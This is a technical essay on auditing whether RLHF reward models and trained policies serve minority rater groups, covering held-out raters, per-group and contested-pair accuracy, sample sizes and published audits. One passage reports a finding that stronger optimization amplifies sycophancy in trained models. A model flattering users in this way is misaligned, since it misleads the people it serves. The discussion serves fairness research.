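Pool size can change the target when a rule protects individuals instead of fixed groups, because each new rater adds another floor or another person who might be the worst off. Suppose one person in 1,000 has preferences unusual enough to change the policy. A random pool of 40 raters has a 4% chance of including at least one such person, and a pool of 4,000 has a 98% chance. Under these rules, a larger pool gives very small minorities more influence, even when their share of the population stays the same.

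## Testing whether a trained model serves the minority

A rule for combining groups' preferences protects a minority only if the trained model follows it. To check this, a developer needs comparisons from raters who contributed no training data, separate scores for each group, and tests of both the policy and the reward model.

### Raters the model has not seen

The simplest test set is a random sample of the comparisons. Most raters then contribute to both training and testing, so a reward model can score well by learning individual raters' habits. If the pool includes only six raters from the minority, high accuracy on their test comparisons is weak evidence that the model predicts the preferences of anyone else in the group. Holding out every comparison by certain raters for testing avoids this problem.

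Even with that precaution, a reward model can rely on other shortcuts. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models memorize features specific to a dataset, such as which language model wrote a response. A stricter test therefore also holds out prompts and includes responses from a language model absent from the training data.

If the developer has trained a separate reward for each group, they also need to assign each held-out rater to a group. The developer should use some of the rater's comparisons to choose the group and the rest to measure accuracy. Using the same comparisons for both makes accuracy look too high.

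Removing test raters who often dissent would defeat the purpose of the audit. Ivey and colleagues point out that standard models of rater quality can make good annotators look unreliable when groups systematically disagree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that quality checks based on agreement don't remove a bias that raters share. Held-out raters from the same vendor may have that bias too, so some test raters should come from elsewhere.

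### Accuracy by group and on contested pairs

For each held-out comparison, the developer checks whether the reward model gives a higher reward to the response the rater chose. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the majority. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy would have been about 69% with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, although the reward model predicted only 42% of the minority's choices.

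A reward model can also have high accuracy on the minority's preferences overall but fail on the pairs where the groups disagree, because the groups may agree about most pairs. The developer should therefore report accuracy on these contested pairs separately.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in hate-speech classifiers. A model trained on majority labels classified 69% of posts correctly overall, 80% of those on which three annotators agreed and 58% of the rest. Training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label didn't help. A model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators did worse on disputed posts, at 55%, perhaps because the researchers averaged those outputs to get one prediction. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models of individual annotators also make larger errors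 for people who disagree more with the others. Recording rater identities therefore doesn't remove the need for this test.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, notes that a model's label can match that of one of three annotators and still count as wrong because the other two outvoted that person. An audit of minority preferences should therefore compare the reward with each rater's own choice rather than the majority label.

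To identify contested pairs, the developer needs several raters from each group to judge the same pair. Jha explains that PRISM can't provide this because only one participant took part in each conversation. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on how Jha handled ties and split votes. The developer should therefore define a contested pair before looking at the reward model's results.

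One set of raters should identify the contested pairs, and a different set should supply the votes used to test the reward on them. Suppose two groups have identical preferences, with 80% of choices on every pair going to the same response. If three raters from each group judge each pair, the two majorities will conflict on 19% of pairs by chance. A reward that always prefers the response favored by 80% would match only 58% of those raters' votes on the conflicting pairs. It would match 80% of new raters' votes on the same pairs, which would show that the groups don't differ.

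The result may also depend on which responses were in the training data. In the earlier 60–40 example, removing response C moves the minority's favorite, B, from first place to second. If raters make no errors, the model's accuracy on the minority's preference between A and B then drops from 100% to zero, even though no rater's preferences have changed. A developer can test for this by retraining without one kind of response, such as those from a particular language model, and checking whether any contested pairs change order. If they do, a good result for the minority may not hold after the next round of data collection.

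### How many comparisons the test needs

To estimate accuracy $p$ with a 95% margin of error $E$, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

independent comparisons. The requirement is largest when $p$ is ½, and a margin of 5 percentage points then takes 384 comparisons from the minority. If the minority is 5% of a random pool with equal workloads, the whole pool has to make about 7,700.

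Comparisons by the same person are not fully independent. If each rater makes $m$ comparisons and one rater's results have correlation $\rho$, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, the same correction as for raters who work in clusters. The table uses $\rho = 0.1$ as an illustration.

| Comparisons per rater | Minority raters | Minority comparisons | Total comparisons in a random pool |
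|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 73 | 730 | 14,600 |
| 50 | 45 | 2,270 | 45,300 |

At this correlation, the developer needs at least 39 minority raters however many comparisons each one makes.

Testing contested pairs takes many more comparisons if the developer finds them by chance. If one pair in ten is contested and each rater makes ten comparisons, each rater judges about one contested pair. The test then needs 384 minority raters, and a random pool large enough to include them would make about 77,000 comparisons. A developer who recruits minority raters directly and shows them only contested pairs needs 73 raters and 730 comparisons.

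Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. If each group's accuracy has a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7.

### From the reward to the policy

A reward model's accuracy on a pair of responses depends only on which one it gives the higher reward, not on how much higher. A model trained on a 52–48 split and one trained on an 80–20 split therefore get the same score on that pair. Optimization can turn even the smaller gap in reward into a large difference in behavior.

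*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. When raters split 52–48, training multiplies the odds in favor of the majority's response by 2.2 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by about 3,000 if it is 0.01.

Some systems instead generate $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward. If a model is equally likely to give either of two responses, the lower-scoring one is chosen only when all $N$ samples are that response. That happens 6% of the time with four samples and 0.4% with eight, no matter how small the difference in reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes both methods and finds that stronger optimization increases any undesirable trait that is overrepresented among high-reward responses. The audit should therefore use the same optimization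 settings as the final system.

To test the policy, the developer generates answers to held-out prompts from both the trained policy and the reference policy. Held-out raters from each group then choose between the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. If minority raters choose the trained policy's answers less than half the time, training has made the model worse for them. The developer should also count how often the trained policy gives the kind of answer the minority prefers on prompts where the groups disagree.

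A language model can replace these raters at lower cost, but it may favor one group. Jha found that three language models used as judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses also reversed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

If the reward accurately represents divided opinion but the policy almost always sides with the majority, the cause may be the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues split this penalty into a term that keeps the policy near the reference and a term that encourages variety. With the right settings, the policy can match the proportions of raters' choices, adjusted for the reference policy. In practice, they found that too much variety lowered the quality of answers.

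### Two audits of reward models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine published reward models on PRISM. They measured how often each model ranked two responses in the same order as the participant, then compared groups defined by nine traits. Depending on the model, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points by religion, 2.7 to 8.1 by location and 0.8 to 5.6 by gender. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps, but the largest model had the widest gap by religion.

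Training data seems to matter too. Two reward models built on the same version of Mistral-7B, but trained on different data, had gaps by location of 8.1 and 5.1 points. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that some reward models match people's opinions better than others, but that which groups they match better is consistent across models.

Some groups in the PRISM audit were tiny, since the dataset has only three Sikh participants, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. At a correlation of 0.1, three people provide no more information than 30 independent comparisons, however many comparisons they make, so the margin of error is at least 18 points. A wide gap by religion could therefore reflect the tastes of a few individuals. The groups may also have asked about different things, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

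Li and colleagues also tried to repair two reward models. They had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then fine-tuned the models to give these answers more equal rewards while penalizing changes to their parameters. The average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. But scores on a standard benchmark also fell. In the second model, they dropped from 91.6 to 81.8 for chat and from 94.5 to 86.1 for reasoning.

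An audit should give each group's accuracy before and after a repair, because a smaller gap in accuracy between groups doesn't by itself show that the repair helped the worst-served ones. A reward model that ranked responses at random would have no gap. Li and colleagues report that accuracy improved for the worst-served groups and sometimes fell slightly for others. They chose the penalty's strength by performance on the test data, which probably makes the repair look somewhat better than it is.

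The study that repaired the rewards didn't train a policy on them. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proves that fairness can carry over from a reward model to the policy when the developer trains the reward model under certain formal constraints, though with a tradeoff in accuracy. The proof doesn't cover rewards repaired by other methods.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) audited a pooled reward in a simulation. Sixty artificial raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The raters belonged to three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. The researchers held out a quarter of the raters and compared the pooled reward with separate rewards for three inferred groups.

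| Reward | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for each group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pooled reward | 46.9% | 56.2%, 41.2%, 40.3% | 15.9 points |
| Separate rewards | 67.9% | 63.5%, 68.8%, 73.1% | 9.6 points |

The pooled reward predicted two groups' preferences less accurately than a coin toss would. The paper calls these groups minorities and the best-predicted group the majority, but all three had the same number of raters, so group size can't explain the difference. The results show that a pooled reward can favor one of several equally large groups.

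The test was also small. It used a quarter of the comparisons, about 80 per group, which gives a margin of error of 11 points even if the comparisons are independent. The two low accuracies are therefore consistent with a true accuracy of 50%. The improvement from separate rewards is larger than this margin, but Gopinadh and colleagues don't say whether they assigned held-out raters to groups using the same choices they scored. If they did, the accuracies for separate rewards are too high.

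### Group differences that come from rater noise

Li and colleagues tested their gaps for statistical significance with a chi-squared test, which treats comparisons as independent. With 20 comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, that assumption makes the test statistic about 2.9 times too large. For one reward model, the difference between six age groups had a p-value of 0.03. Dividing the statistic by 2.9 would raise the p-value to about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. Most of the models had far smaller p-values for location, which are harder to explain as noise.

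A developer can allow for the correlation by resampling raters instead of comparisons. This means drawing raters at random with replacement, keeping all of each person's comparisons, and recalculating the gap. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the gap. To see how large a gap arises by chance, the developer can shuffle the group labels among the raters and measure the gap again.

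*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* estimates the smallest number of ratings needed to distinguish two simulated models. One model matched the human ratings, and the other had 30% of its ratings randomly altered. The human ratings came from DICES, in which 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations.

As mentioned earlier, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the researchers tracked raters across conversations and used a measure that compares the whole distribution of ratings. When they measured accuracy against the most common rating, the best number stayed at 40. With only 20% of the ratings altered, 25,000 ratings seemed to be enough for accuracy to distinguish the models when the researchers ignored rater identities, but even 50,000 weren't enough when they tracked raters.

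On a dataset of toxic comments, tracking raters increased the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The researchers left demographic groups for future work, so these numbers apply to comparing models, not to measuring gaps between groups.

Groups may also differ in how consistently their members choose. If one group follows its settled preferences 90% of the time and another 70%, a reward that ranks every pair as both groups do will still show a gap of 20 points. Repeated comparisons can reveal this. If raters' errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, and a group's members repeat their choices with probability $R$, the highest accuracy any reward can reach for that group is

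$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

In this example, the groups repeat their choices 82% and 58% of the time, which gives accuracy ceilings of 90% and 70%. The reward model has reached both ceilings, so the gap disappears when the developer measures accuracy relative to each group's ceiling.

### Separating pool size from group share

If a reward model serves a minority badly, an audit of that one model can't show whether the rater pool was too small or the minority's share of it was too low. A developer can find out by training the same kind of reward model on different samples from one large dataset. The table shows a possible design.

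| Training run | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Minority's group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Double the raters, same total | 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Double the raters, same work each | 800 | 20 | 16,000 | 20% |
| Double the share | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Halve the share | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 10% |

Hiring more raters usually means collecting more comparisons too, so the developer can double the pool either with or without increasing the total number of comparisons. All the runs should use the same prompts and responses, and the same held-out raters should test them. The developer should repeat each run with several random draws of raters and record the reward lead on contested pairs, the minority's accuracy and the behavior of the trained policy.

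If a minority's influence depends only on its share of the pool, doubling the number of raters while keeping the shares fixed won't change the average lead. In the earlier example, where the majority picks $a$ in 90% of its choices and the minority in 10%, the pooled lead of $a$ should average about 1.05 in the first three runs, 0.32 when the minority's share doubles, and 1.52 when it halves. If a larger pool itself protects minorities, the lead should also shrink when the pool doubles and the shares stay the same.

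A larger pool could instead hurt the minority by removing the wins it gets by chance, so the developer needs to count the contested pairs the minority wins as well as measure the average lead.

If each group has its own reward, the accuracy of the minority's reward should depend on how many comparisons the minority makes. It makes 1,600 in the baseline run and when twice as many raters split the same total number of comparisons, so its reward should be about equally accurate in both. It makes 3,200 when the pool doubles with the same work per rater and when the minority's share doubles, so those two runs should help it about equally. Under a pooled reward, by contrast, only the larger share should reduce the majority's average lead.
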